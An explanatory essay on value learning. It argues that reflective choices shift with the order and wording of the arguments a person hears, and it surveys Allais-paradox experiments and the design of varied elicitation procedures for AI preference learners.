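# Treating the procedure-sensitivity of reflective choices as uncertainty in value learning

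## What does it mean to treat procedure-sensitivity as uncertainty?

Value learning means building AI systems that infer what a person wants from that person's choices, statements or feedback. The system or statistical model that makes the inference is called a preference learner. Most preference learners work from quick judgements in which someone picks one of two options. Some designers would rather use the choices people make after thinking, but people who reconsider a choice often reach different answers depending on which arguments they hear and how those arguments are ordered and worded. One response is to run the reflection in several ways and treat disagreement among the results as uncertainty about what the person prefers.

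### From first answers to reflective choices

The dominant form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which they prefer. They then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each output, to predict these preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Fitting the reward model this way assumes that a true reward function exists and that people's stated preferences reflect it "up to noise". On that assumption, if a person answers the same question differently on two days, the two answers are noisy measurements of the same quantity.

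Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute the assumption. They draw on decades of research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In one dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, an annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Wording cannot explain the difference, because the exchange was identical each time. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, 16.7% of the paired ratings of equivalent but differently worded requests were more than 30 points apart. This looks more like an effect of wording, but nobody rated an identical request twice, so some of the gap may be ordinary fluctuation.

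If people build preferences while answering, a designer has a reason to slow the answering down. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a preference learner built around a conversation. The user names a value, such as respectfulness, and comments on examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features lie behind the comments and suggests others the user might consider. After the user responds, the system asks about the examples it is least sure of. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour. Across two studies with a total of 30 participants, this learner was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. However, participants labelled the test scenarios after their dialogue, so the gain shows that a conversation helps to predict the labels people give after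 having it. The same people might have given different labels if the model had suggested other features, and the studies could not detect this.

A reflective choice is one that a person makes or confirms after considering arguments about it or seeing an inconsistency. The elicitation procedure is everything about how a system obtains the choice: the arguments it shows, their order, the wording, the display and the ways to revise an answer. Procedure-sensitivity is the tendency of a person's answer to change with the elicitation procedure when the options being chosen between stay the same. It violates procedure invariance, which Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, describe as the requirement that two ways of eliciting someone's preferences yield the same ranking.

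### The Allais problem

Risky choice supplies a compact example, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. It consists of two choices. In the first, a person picks between:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

In the second, the same person picks between:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
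- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Each choice seems sensible by itself, but a problem appears when a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides all four gambles.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
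| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Under the sure-thing principle, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so the chooser should ignore the last column. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Anyone who follows the principle and prefers A to B must therefore also prefer C to D, so the common pair of choices, A and D, violates it.

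The same conflict appears in the algebra of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, on which a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

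0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are. When the problem gives only probabilities and no tickets, the choices violate "independence", the closely related rule for lotteries, which says that mixing each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportion should not change which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) shows the mixture by splitting each gamble into an 11% part and an 89% part. In both choices, the 11% part offers either a certain $1 million or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The choices differ only in the 89% part, which is the same for both gambles within each choice.

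A preference learner that assumes expected utility can find no utility function that fits both A and D. It has to treat at least one of the choices as a mistake, and the algebra doesn't show which. It is also disputed whether either choice is a mistake. Mongin (2018) argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was concerned with how a rational and reflective person may choose, and that economists only later recast his example as a finding about how people behave. One defence of the common pair, A and D, is that someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, and may reasonably mind that more than losing a gamble they were unlikely to win. Another is that a person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Supporters of the principle answer that people who break it will contradict their own plans over time or turn down free information. Philosophers and economists have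 argued about this for seventy years, so an AI system that presents only one side is taking a position.

### One user and two orders

Suppose a user, Ruth, has an AI assistant that will manage her savings and needs to know how she weighs a certain gain against a larger, uncertain one. She picks A and D. The assistant points out the conflict, shows her the ticket table and argues for the sure-thing principle. She finds the argument convincing, keeps A and changes D to C. (Leonard Savage, the statistician who formulated the principle, first made the common choices and later corrected them in the same way.) The assistant then makes the opposing case, that a certain gain is worth giving up a chance at a larger one, but when neither option is certain, the bigger prize at nearly the same odds is the better bet. Ruth has already accepted a principle that rules this out, so she takes the argument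 as a description of the feeling that misled her and stays with A and C.

Now suppose the assistant presents the opposing case first. Ruth recognises her own reasons in it and confirms A and D. When she then sees the ticket table, she follows the argument but concludes that the principle leaves out something she cares about, so she keeps her original choices. She has considered the same options and arguments as before, with only the order of the arguments changed.

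Gold and List model how this can happen. A person considers propositions one at a time and has an initial disposition to accept or not accept each of them. When a new proposition conflicts with what she has already accepted, she follows the implications of the earlier ones and overrules her disposition on the new one. Ruth is disposed to accept that A is better than B, that shared outcomes should not matter, and that when no option is certain, the bigger prize at similar odds is better. The first two together entail C over D, and the third entails D over C. Ruth adopts the conclusion of whichever argument she considers first, then rejects the other argument because it conflicts with that conclusion. Gold and List show that such a process can reach opposite conclusions on a question if and only if the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about it, meaning that one consistent set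 of propositions she is disposed to accept entails a claim and another consistent set entails its denial.

This is a condition under which order can matter. For order to matter in practice, different presentations must also lead people to consider the propositions in different orders, and Gold and List leave that to experiment. They devised the model to explain the effects of how options are worded and the difference between choosing and pricing, so applying it to competing arguments is an extension. The rule for settling conflicts is also an assumption. A person who revised her earlier conclusions to fit each new idea would side with whichever argument came last. But under either rule, Ruth's answers vary systematically. If ten copies of Ruth as she was at the start were each given the principle first, the model would predict C for all of them.

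### Three readings of the same answers

The simplest learner records the last answer. If Ruth's assistant happened to put the principle first, it stores A and C, infers that she obeys the sure-thing principle, and applies the principle to later decisions she may never look at. This is partly justified, since the answer is hers and she confirmed it after hearing both sides. But she would have confirmed the opposite answer just as readily, and the stored record doesn't include that. Blair and colleagues' system does track a kind of uncertainty, which is high when the language model gives nearly equal probability to "respectful" and "disrespectful". However, it computes this from a single conversation, so it can report near-certainty about a user who would have reached a different answer in another conversation.

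Suppose a second learner averages Ruth's answers over twenty fresh sessions, ten in each order, and gets ten Cs and ten Ds. A standard noise model assumes that the probability of each answer depends on the utility gap between the options, so the learner would take the even split to mean that Ruth is indifferent. Two thousand sessions with the same split would make it more confident, but Ruth was not indifferent in any session. An indifferent person should choose D once $100 is added to its prize, whereas Ruth would still choose C in the sessions where she had accepted the principle. The average also depends on how many sessions the designer runs in each order, so the learner would infer a preference for C if the designer ran fifteen in the first order and five in the second.

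Ghafouri and colleagues grant that averaging is often reasonable. If someone picks one option in 75% of contexts, it is often right to treat this as a weak preference, provided the contexts bring different legitimate considerations to mind. They object that the same averaging is also applied to people with no view at all, and to variation that depends on wording or position, which a model should not learn. They also report that errors need not cancel out. In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators scored requests about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Some of that gap may come from the scale itself, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. A statistician could also add a term for order to the noise model and subtract its effect, but for Ruth this would give the midpoint between her two answers, which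 is again indifference.

The third learner keeps the answers separate and records which procedure produced each. Ruth chose A over B in both orders, so the learner can be fairly confident about that preference. For the choice between C and D, it gives weight to two accounts of her, one in which she accepts the sure-thing principle and one in which she values certainty in a way the principle forbids. More sessions of the same two kinds will not make it favour either account, because the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the procedures rather than from too little data. How wide the uncertainty should be depends on how the variation between procedures compares with the variation within each.

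Ruth knows the odds and the prizes exactly, so this uncertainty is about values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, about the state of the world, from axiological uncertainty, about one's own values. Ruth may well be unsure how she values certainty and risk. The learner's uncertainty is about Ruth's values, and it could remain even if she felt sure of her answer at the end of each session.

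### The proposal

The proposal is to elicit the same reflective choice from the same person under several procedures, which vary the order, wording or selection of arguments but keep the options the same. If the person's answers differ more between procedures than when one procedure is repeated, the system treats the excess variation as uncertainty about what the person prefers, instead of averaging it away as noise. The system then acts on that uncertainty until something other than more repetition resolves it.

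Treating procedure-sensitivity as uncertainty combines parts that researchers have studied separately. Blair and colleagues tested a learner that takes reflective dialogue as its input, with one dialogue per person. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in existing ratings, and they propose repairing the questions and excluding or downweighting the least stable answers. They say it remains open whether such filtering or weighting improves the resulting reward model. Gold and List offer a theory of why order can matter but ran no experiment. The experiments on reflection and the Allais problem date mostly from the 1970s and did not concern AI. In one of them, as Mongin recounts, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave some people the arguments after they had chosen and gave others the arguments first. The two arrangements gave opposite results, and Slovic and Tversky drew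 no overall conclusion because they could not reconcile them.

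## How much do reflective choices about risk depend on the procedure?

Experimenters have asked people to reconsider Allais-type choices in two main ways. Some show people an argument against the choices they have just made. Others ask people whether they accept a general rule, have them choose between lotteries, and then point out where their choices break the rule. After reading arguments, about as many people abandon the sure-thing principle as adopt it. People who endorse rules in advance more often change a choice to fit the rule than give up the rule, although a team that revised this procedure got the opposite result. Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted.

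### Arguments against a person's own choices

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a set of choices that included a version of the Allais problem. People who broke the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, people who followed it read Allais's argument against it, and everyone chose again. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few people revised their answers and that breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. Slovic and Tversky got the opposite result when people read the arguments before choosing. But the choices were hypothetical, and with 29 people, sampling error alone can move a share near one half by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

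Economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, and published the results in 2024. Participants made 30 choices between lotteries, and two of those choices formed an Allais-type problem. In both, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same amount whichever lottery the person picked, and a strip of numbered tickets on the screen showed this. The participants then saw their two choices again, together with the argument against them, and chose a second time. The economists told them in the instructions that they did not have to follow the advice. A random draw decided which of each person's choices would count for payment.

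At first, 87 people followed the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it. Savage's argument led 32 of the 60 to follow the principle. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 switched to the pattern he defended and another two broke the principle in the reverse direction. In total, 65 of the 147 people (44%) changed sides, but overall compliance barely shows this because the number breaking the principle rose only from 60 to 61.

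The mix of violations also changed. Before the arguments, the violators split roughly evenly between Allais's pattern, which takes the safer lottery in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 showed Allais's pattern and 11 the reverse. The economists knew of no argument for the reverse pattern, so people who started with it could read only arguments for changing their choices, and 16 of them switched to choices that fit the principle. People's final choices depended partly on which patterns they were shown arguments for.

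Some of the 65 would probably have switched without reading an argument. Everyone in the experiment saw one before choosing again, so the experiment can't measure response noise, the variation that appears when someone simply repeats the same procedure. But noise alone should have left the violations split about as evenly as before. People may also have switched to please the experimenter. The economists reply that 53% of those who read Savage's argument switched, compared with only 36% of those who read Allais's, whereas people who just wanted to please would have followed either. But half of the people who switched after reading Savage's argument had started with the pattern that nobody defends, which weakens this reply. Among those who began with Allais's pattern, 16 adopted the principle and 17 kept the pattern. A related experiment offers better reassurance, because people who saw both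 arguments were about as likely to switch as people who saw only the opposing one.

The same economists published a follow-up in 2025, which again found that violations persist after people read arguments for the principle, according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026). The first experiment showed that violations can persist in a group even when many of its members change their choices.

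### Endorsing a rule before choosing

Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that an argument from an experimenter carries the experimenter's authority. They wanted participants to confront a conflict between two of their own choices, a rule and a set of lotteries. Their main experiment tested six axioms of rational choice with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw general rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves. Suppose a participant endorsed transitivity, then picked lottery X over Y and Y over Z. Their choice between X and Z would be set to X, and they might be paid whatever X produced. Endorsing a rule could therefore cost participants money if it led to choices they disliked.

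The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected because earlier experiments suggested that people would break the axioms. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their lottery choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

About 83% of participants endorsed the independence axiom, and 75% of those who endorsed it went on to break it at least once, which produced 96 conflicts. Participants resolved 34% of these conflicts by changing their lottery choices to fit the axiom and 16% by dropping the axiom. They left 47% as they were, and in the remaining 3% they made changes that did not remove the conflict. The last four percentages are shares of conflicts rather than of people, since one person could break the axiom up to three times.

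Across all six axioms, people changed their lottery choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by the person's own standards, but warn against generalising too far. The case is weaker for independence, where people left nearly half of the conflicts unresolved, and it is hard to know why. Some may have accepted the rule in general but wanted an exception. Others may have been tired, since people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise under a given axiom and 40% at their last. That difference could be chance, but in a version that charged $1 for declining a rule, which led to more endorsements and so to more conflicts, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

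Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested whether people will follow any rule they are shown. For each axiom, they wrote an opposite meant to be unattractive. The opposite of independence says that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with a third should reverse the preference. Only 14% endorsed it. When those people's lottery choices conflicted with the rule, they changed their choices to fit it in 24% of cases and dropped the rule in 28%.

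An online version with 500 people focused on independence, which 75% endorsed, while 25% endorsed its opposite. When people's lottery choices broke the rule they had endorsed, they changed those choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because people who scored worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to endorse the opposite. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the revisions to the appeal of independence in particular. Some people may change their choices to match whatever they have already agreed to, as Ruth keeps whichever conclusion she reaches first.

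The online data also contain a hint about how people revised. Participants took a test of whether they check an intuitive but wrong answer before giving it. Those with below-average scores changed their lotteries in 36% of conflicts over independence and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their lotteries in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. People who changed their lotteries first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the axiom. A fast answer can reflect a strong preference, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, but it can also be an easy way to finish. This difference matters for a preference learner, which would record both as reflective choices.

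### Revising the endorsement procedure

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, kept the sequence of endorsing, choosing and revising but changed much of what surrounded it. They ran the experiment at the University of Bonn and tested four axioms:

- Stochastic dominance: pick the lottery that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some amount.
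- Transitivity: someone who picks X over Y and Y over Z should pick X over Z.
- Consistency: treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it in both with some other outcome should not change which lottery is better.

The common pair of choices in the Allais problem, A and D, violates branch independence. The experiment did not include the more general independence axiom, so its results on branch independence are the most relevant to the sure-thing principle.

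Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules used in the earlier experiment. Critics had suggested that these absurd rules helped make the genuine axioms look sensible. The researchers also called a rule a "choice assistant" and told participants what the assistant would have picked, without describing the participants' own choices as inconsistent. Endorsement was much lower for some axioms. Only 40% endorsed branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio, while 83% still endorsed stochastic dominance. The explanations of the axioms also differed, so leaving out the opposite rules may not account for the whole gap.

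Another change was to show which prizes the two lotteries paid on the same ticket. In one problem, both lotteries had a 20% chance of paying €30. The first also had a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for the second, and both otherwise paid nothing. Judged by these odds alone, the first is plainly better. But the display also showed a block of 20 tickets out of 100 on which the first paid nothing and the second paid €30. Someone who expects to regret missing that €30 has a reason to pick the second that isn't visible from the odds alone. One group saw this information in a table and another in words.

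The revision stage also changed. In Ohio, people revisited only their conflicts, one at a time. In Bonn, everyone revisited all their choices, including those that already fitted the rule, and saw all the choices relevant to an axiom together. Someone who had broken a rule twice could notice this and take it as a sign that they didn't want to follow it.

Finally, Herweg and colleagues analysed everyone, including people who had not endorsed the axiom at the start. They call a violation a mistake if the person ends the experiment endorsing the axiom and no longer breaking it, and intentional if the person ends by declining the axiom and still breaking it. The two main groups contained 237 people, so the four axioms gave 948 cases. In 59% of these the person never broke the axiom, and in 16% the behaviour fitted neither definition. About 70% of the remaining cases were intentional violations.

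### How much of the gap comes from counting?

The percentages that Herweg and colleagues report imply 167 intentional cases and 73 mistakes. In 118 of the 167, the person declined the axiom both at the start and at the end. Nielsen and Rehbeck would not have asked these people to reconsider, because they offered revisions only when someone had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. Restricting the Bonn data to people who endorsed the axiom at the start leaves 49 intentional cases and 71 mistakes, so the intentional share falls from 70% to 41%. Herweg and colleagues report a fall of close to 30 points for each axiom.

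There are reasons for either count. Someone who declines a rule, breaks it, sees the choice it implies and changes nothing may be acting on a settled view, and leaving such people out makes the axioms look more popular than they are. But a bored or confused person would also change nothing, and in about 90% of cases people gave the same answer about the axiom at the end as at the start. Either way, the 30-point difference comes from the method of counting rather than from procedure-sensitivity, because both counts use the same people and the same answers.

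Restricting the Bonn data in this way also makes the two experiments easier to compare, since both then include only people who endorsed a rule, broke it, and either dropped it or changed their lottery choices. The table shows the share of these resolved cases in which people kept their choices and dropped the rule. The Ohio figures can be calculated from the published results.

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck, endorsers | Herweg and colleagues, endorsers | Herweg and colleagues, everyone | Herweg and colleagues, everyone, plain list of odds |
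|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 42% | 12.8% | 45.3% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43.4% | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45.0% | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 62.5% | 90.6% | 86.5% |

Large differences remain among the endorsers, and their direction depends on the axiom. In Ohio, nobody who broke branch independence dropped it, and 12 people changed their lottery choices to fit it. In Bonn, most of the endorsers whose cases were clear-cut dropped it. For stochastic dominance, however, Bonn participants sided with the rule more often. A general tendency of one procedure to favour axioms would not produce this pattern. The two teams used different lotteries, which probably matters, and their consistency tests also differed greatly. Ohio participants faced the same choice twice, whereas in Bonn the probabilities stayed the same but the prizes fell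 on different tickets, which could give a person who dislikes regret a reason to answer differently.

The last column shows the effect of changing only the display. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries as a plain list of odds, the format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. Violations of stochastic dominance, which 52% of people had committed with the fuller displays, disappeared. Violations of consistency fell from 40% to 27%, while those of transitivity rose from 28% to 45% and those of branch independence from 40% to 47%. For the three axioms that people still broke, the share of clear-cut violations that were intentional hardly changed. The display affected how often people broke an axiom much more than what they did about it afterwards. This suggests that reflection can be less sensitive than first answers to at least one part of the procedure, although the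 comparison is between groups and covers only three axioms.

### Differences between the rules

Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the Ohio data to see whether the result for six axioms combined held for each axiom separately. They tested whether people changed their lotteries to fit a genuine axiom more often than to fit its opposite, correcting for the fact that some people contributed many more conflicts than others. The difference was reliable for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that someone who picks X from a set of three should still pick X when one of the other two is removed. For the independence axiom, they found no reliable difference in either the laboratory or the online data.

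People who break independence may be rejecting it, as in Slovic and Tversky's experiment, but the evidence doesn't establish this. In the Ohio experiment, people resolved conflicts over independence by changing their lottery choices about twice as often as by dropping the axiom, and most often they did neither. Bayle and colleagues offer another explanation, that axioms about mixtures of lotteries are hard to follow, so people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out. A person's recorded responses can be the same whether they fail to understand an axiom or understand and reject it. There is too little data to say much about some of the other axioms. The Ohio experiment produced only eight conflicts with the opposite of branch independence and seven with the opposite of consistency.

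To retest one of the stronger results, Bayle and colleagues recruited 451 people online and ran a version limited to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of these, 78% endorsed the axiom and 51% endorsed its opposite, so at least 29% must have endorsed two rules that contradict each other. Among people who had endorsed and broken the axiom, the average person corrected 21% of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. People therefore still corrected violations of the axiom more often than violations of its opposite, but both rates were much lower than in the Ohio laboratory, where the averages were 71% and 17%. Online participants may pay less attention, and the researchers had also altered most of the lotteries to make each conflict easier to interpret. A designer estimating how often people correct violations of the axiom would get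 a figure more than three times as high from the laboratory study as from the online one.

### From groups to individuals

Differences between these experiments' results can't be attributed to the procedure alone, because the studies differ in several ways at once. Participants in Osnabrück read reasons for breaking the principle, whereas those in Ohio saw a rule and their own choices. The Ohio participants had endorsed the rule beforehand, in abstract form, and only people whose choices conflicted with a rule had a chance to revise. The lotteries, sums of money, countries and definitions of a mistake also varied. The display comparison in Bonn is the clearest case of researchers changing only one feature, and it found little effect on the intentional share. Nobody has done the same for the two features that look most likely to matter, which are whether people hear a case against the rule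 and whether they committed to it in advance.

Even a perfect comparison of groups would not show how many people's choices depend on the procedure. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two procedures, and 40% choose in line with the sure-thing principle under one and 60% under the other. As few as 20% of people might answer differently under the two procedures. But everyone might, if 40% would follow the principle only under the first procedure and the other 60% only under the second. A preference learner would have good reason to be confident about most of its users if only 20% would change their answers, but about none of them if everyone would.

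None of the experiments on reflection described here puts the same person through several reflective procedures. Researchers have, however, compared the quick answers a person gives under different procedures. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and later state a price for each. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one. The same person's preference could therefore change with the procedure, but nobody had given these people arguments or shown them the inconsistency.

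A survey about retirement savings by Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball comes closer. As Nielsen and Rehbeck describe it, each person answered equivalent questions framed in different ways, then saw an explanation of where their answers disagreed and could revise them. But the procedure for reflection was the same for everyone. The Osnabrück experiment has a similar gap. In it, 33 people gave up the sure-thing principle after reading Allais's argument, but its results don't show how many of them would have kept it if they had also read Savage's.

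## How can the order and wording of a reflection be varied without spoiling it?

To learn whether Ruth's answer depends on the procedure, her assistant would have to change how it presents the choice without changing the choice itself. It would also have to ask her more than once, and by the second time she would already know the arguments. Experimenters have good methods for planning the changes, but they can only partly correct for what she remembers.

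### Planning the variations

The assistant can vary at least four features of Ruth's reflection while keeping every prize and probability the same. It can begin with the argument for or against the sure-thing principle. It can say that B has "a 1% chance of nothing" or "a 99% chance of at least $1 million". It can state the principle abstractly, as a rule about outcomes that two options share, or concretely, by pointing to tickets 12 to 100. And it can show her the choice between A and B before or after the choice between C and D.

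The two versions of a feature must describe the same options, and it is easy to get this wrong. Psychologists often study wording with the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. More people choose the certain programme when they read that "200 people will be saved" than when they read that "400 people will die". But some readers may take "200" to mean "at least 200", which would make the programmes different and give those readers a good reason to answer differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, doubt that this explains their own results, because the same wording had less effect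 when the problem came second. A designer can avoid the ambiguity by writing "exactly 200".

Ruth's assistant should also keep the ticket table on the screen in every version and vary only the words around it. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox found that people choose differently between the same lotteries depending on how the lotteries are displayed.

Two versions of three features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 procedures.

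| Procedure | First argument | Wording of options | Statement of principle | In the balanced half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for the principle | chance of winning | abstract | yes |
| 2 | for the principle | chance of winning | concrete | no |
| 3 | for the principle | chance of nothing | abstract | no |
| 4 | for the principle | chance of nothing | concrete | yes |
| 5 | against the principle | chance of winning | abstract | no |
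| 6 | against the principle | chance of winning | concrete | yes |
| 7 | against the principle | chance of nothing | abstract | yes |
| 8 | against the principle | chance of nothing | concrete | no |

Statisticians call the full set a factorial design. Eight reflections are a lot for one person, so a designer might run only procedures 1, 4, 6 and 7, which form a fractional factorial design. Each version of each feature appears in two of the four, and each pair of versions from different features appears once. This is a form of counterbalancing, or arranging orders and wordings so that each appears equally often in each position.

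Using only half of the procedures can suggest an effect of order where there is none. Suppose the order of the arguments makes no difference to Ruth, and she follows the principle only when she reads about the chance of nothing and also sees the principle stated concretely. In the full set, she would follow it in procedures 4 and 8. Procedure 4 begins with the argument for the principle and procedure 8 with the argument against it, so the designer would correctly find no effect of order. But the half includes only procedure 4. Ruth would then follow the principle in one of the two procedures that begin with the argument for it and in neither of the other two, which looks like an effect of order. In the four procedures left out, the apparent effect would be equally large but in the opposite direction.

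In either half, the effect of each feature cannot be separated from the joint effect of the other two, so a designer who runs only four procedures is assuming that such joint effects are small. Adding the fourth feature, which choice comes first, makes 16 procedures. In a well-chosen half of those, the effect of each feature is mixed only with the joint effect of the other three, which is more likely to be small, but the joint effects of different pairs of features are mixed with one another.

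### How early reasons affect later ones

In Gold and List's model, order effects arise because people want to stay consistent with what they have already accepted. Query theory instead attributes them to memory. According to the theory, people evaluate options by asking themselves about one at a time, and retrieving reasons for the first interferes with retrieving reasons for the second. The first option therefore ends up with more reasons in its favour.

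Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, applied this to the endowment effect. People who own something, such as a mug, typically ask at least twice as much to sell it as non-owners would accept in place of one. Owners tend to think first of reasons to keep the mug, and non-owners of reasons to prefer the money. When the experimenters had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap could disappear.

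In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (2020), Wall, Crookes and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the disease problem with 720 lives at stake. In their first study, 170 people typed their thoughts before choosing. Of those who read about lives saved, 71% chose the certain programme, compared with 55% of those who read about deaths. On average, the first group listed 1.18 more thoughts in favour of the certain programme than in favour of the risky one, while the second group listed 0.41 more. The first group also tended to list thoughts in favour of the certain programme earlier, although that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

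These results show only that thoughts and choices go together. In the second study, the researchers controlled the order of thoughts by telling 534 people which programme to list reasons for first. When the assigned order matched the one that the wording usually prompts, describing the outcomes as lives saved multiplied the odds of choosing the certain programme by about 5.8. When the order was reversed, the same description multiplied the odds by only about 2.0. A later study, with a more vivid story about children with Ebola, gave similar figures of 5.2 and 1.8. In each of these studies, the published coefficients imply that listing reasons for the certain programme first multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.7 across both wordings.

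The order of reasons mattered even though everyone had to consider both sides, and reversing it did not cancel the effect of wording, so a designer has to vary both order and wording. The results may not carry over directly to Ruth, because these people had to think of their own reasons, while her assistant supplies the second argument even if the first would have stopped her from thinking of it.

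Other research suggests the opposite, that later arguments count for more. Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, describe a model by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn in which an argument shifts a belief in proportion to how far the belief has left to move. Suppose Ruth's confidence in the sure-thing principle starts at 50 out of 100, and she hears one argument for it and one against, each moving her 40% of the way to its end of the scale. If she hears the argument for the principle first, her confidence rises to 70 and then falls to 42. In the reverse order, it falls to 30 and then rises to 58. Psychologists call this advantage for later information "recency" and an advantage for earlier information "primacy". The model can produce either, depending on the conditions, so a designer who doesn't know which to expect needs to run both orders.

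Burns and colleagues also review experiments in which the first of two items had less influence on people's final judgement if they gave a rating after it than if they rated only at the end. Whether the assistant asks Ruth for an answer between the two arguments is therefore another feature of the procedure that is easy to vary by accident.

The order of the choices can matter as well as the order of the arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields to rate moral dilemmas from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one dilemma, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. Participants rated this 3.2 on average when it came first, but 4.2 when it followed a dilemma in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. The average rating for pushing or dropping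 the person changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. If Ruth is sure about A and B but not about C and D, showing her A and B first could similarly shift her answer about C and D.

The order of concrete cases may also affect which abstract principles people accept, but the evidence for this is less clear. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the share of philosophers who agreed that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. In the later study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

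### Wordings that persist

A wording can continue to affect people after they have seen its opposite. Sparks and Ledgerwood, in *Age Attenuates the Negativity Bias in Reframing Effects*, pooled eight studies with 2,452 participants. In one, people rated a governor after reading either that 40% of threatened jobs had been saved or that 60% had been lost. They then read the other description and rated the governor again. Across the eight studies, first ratings were about 21 points higher on a 100-point scale after the positive wording than after the negative one. When people saw the opposite wording, their ratings moved towards it by 13.5 points on average. They would have moved about 21 points if the first wording had stopped mattering, so roughly a third of its effect remained, though some people may only have wanted to stay close to their first rating.

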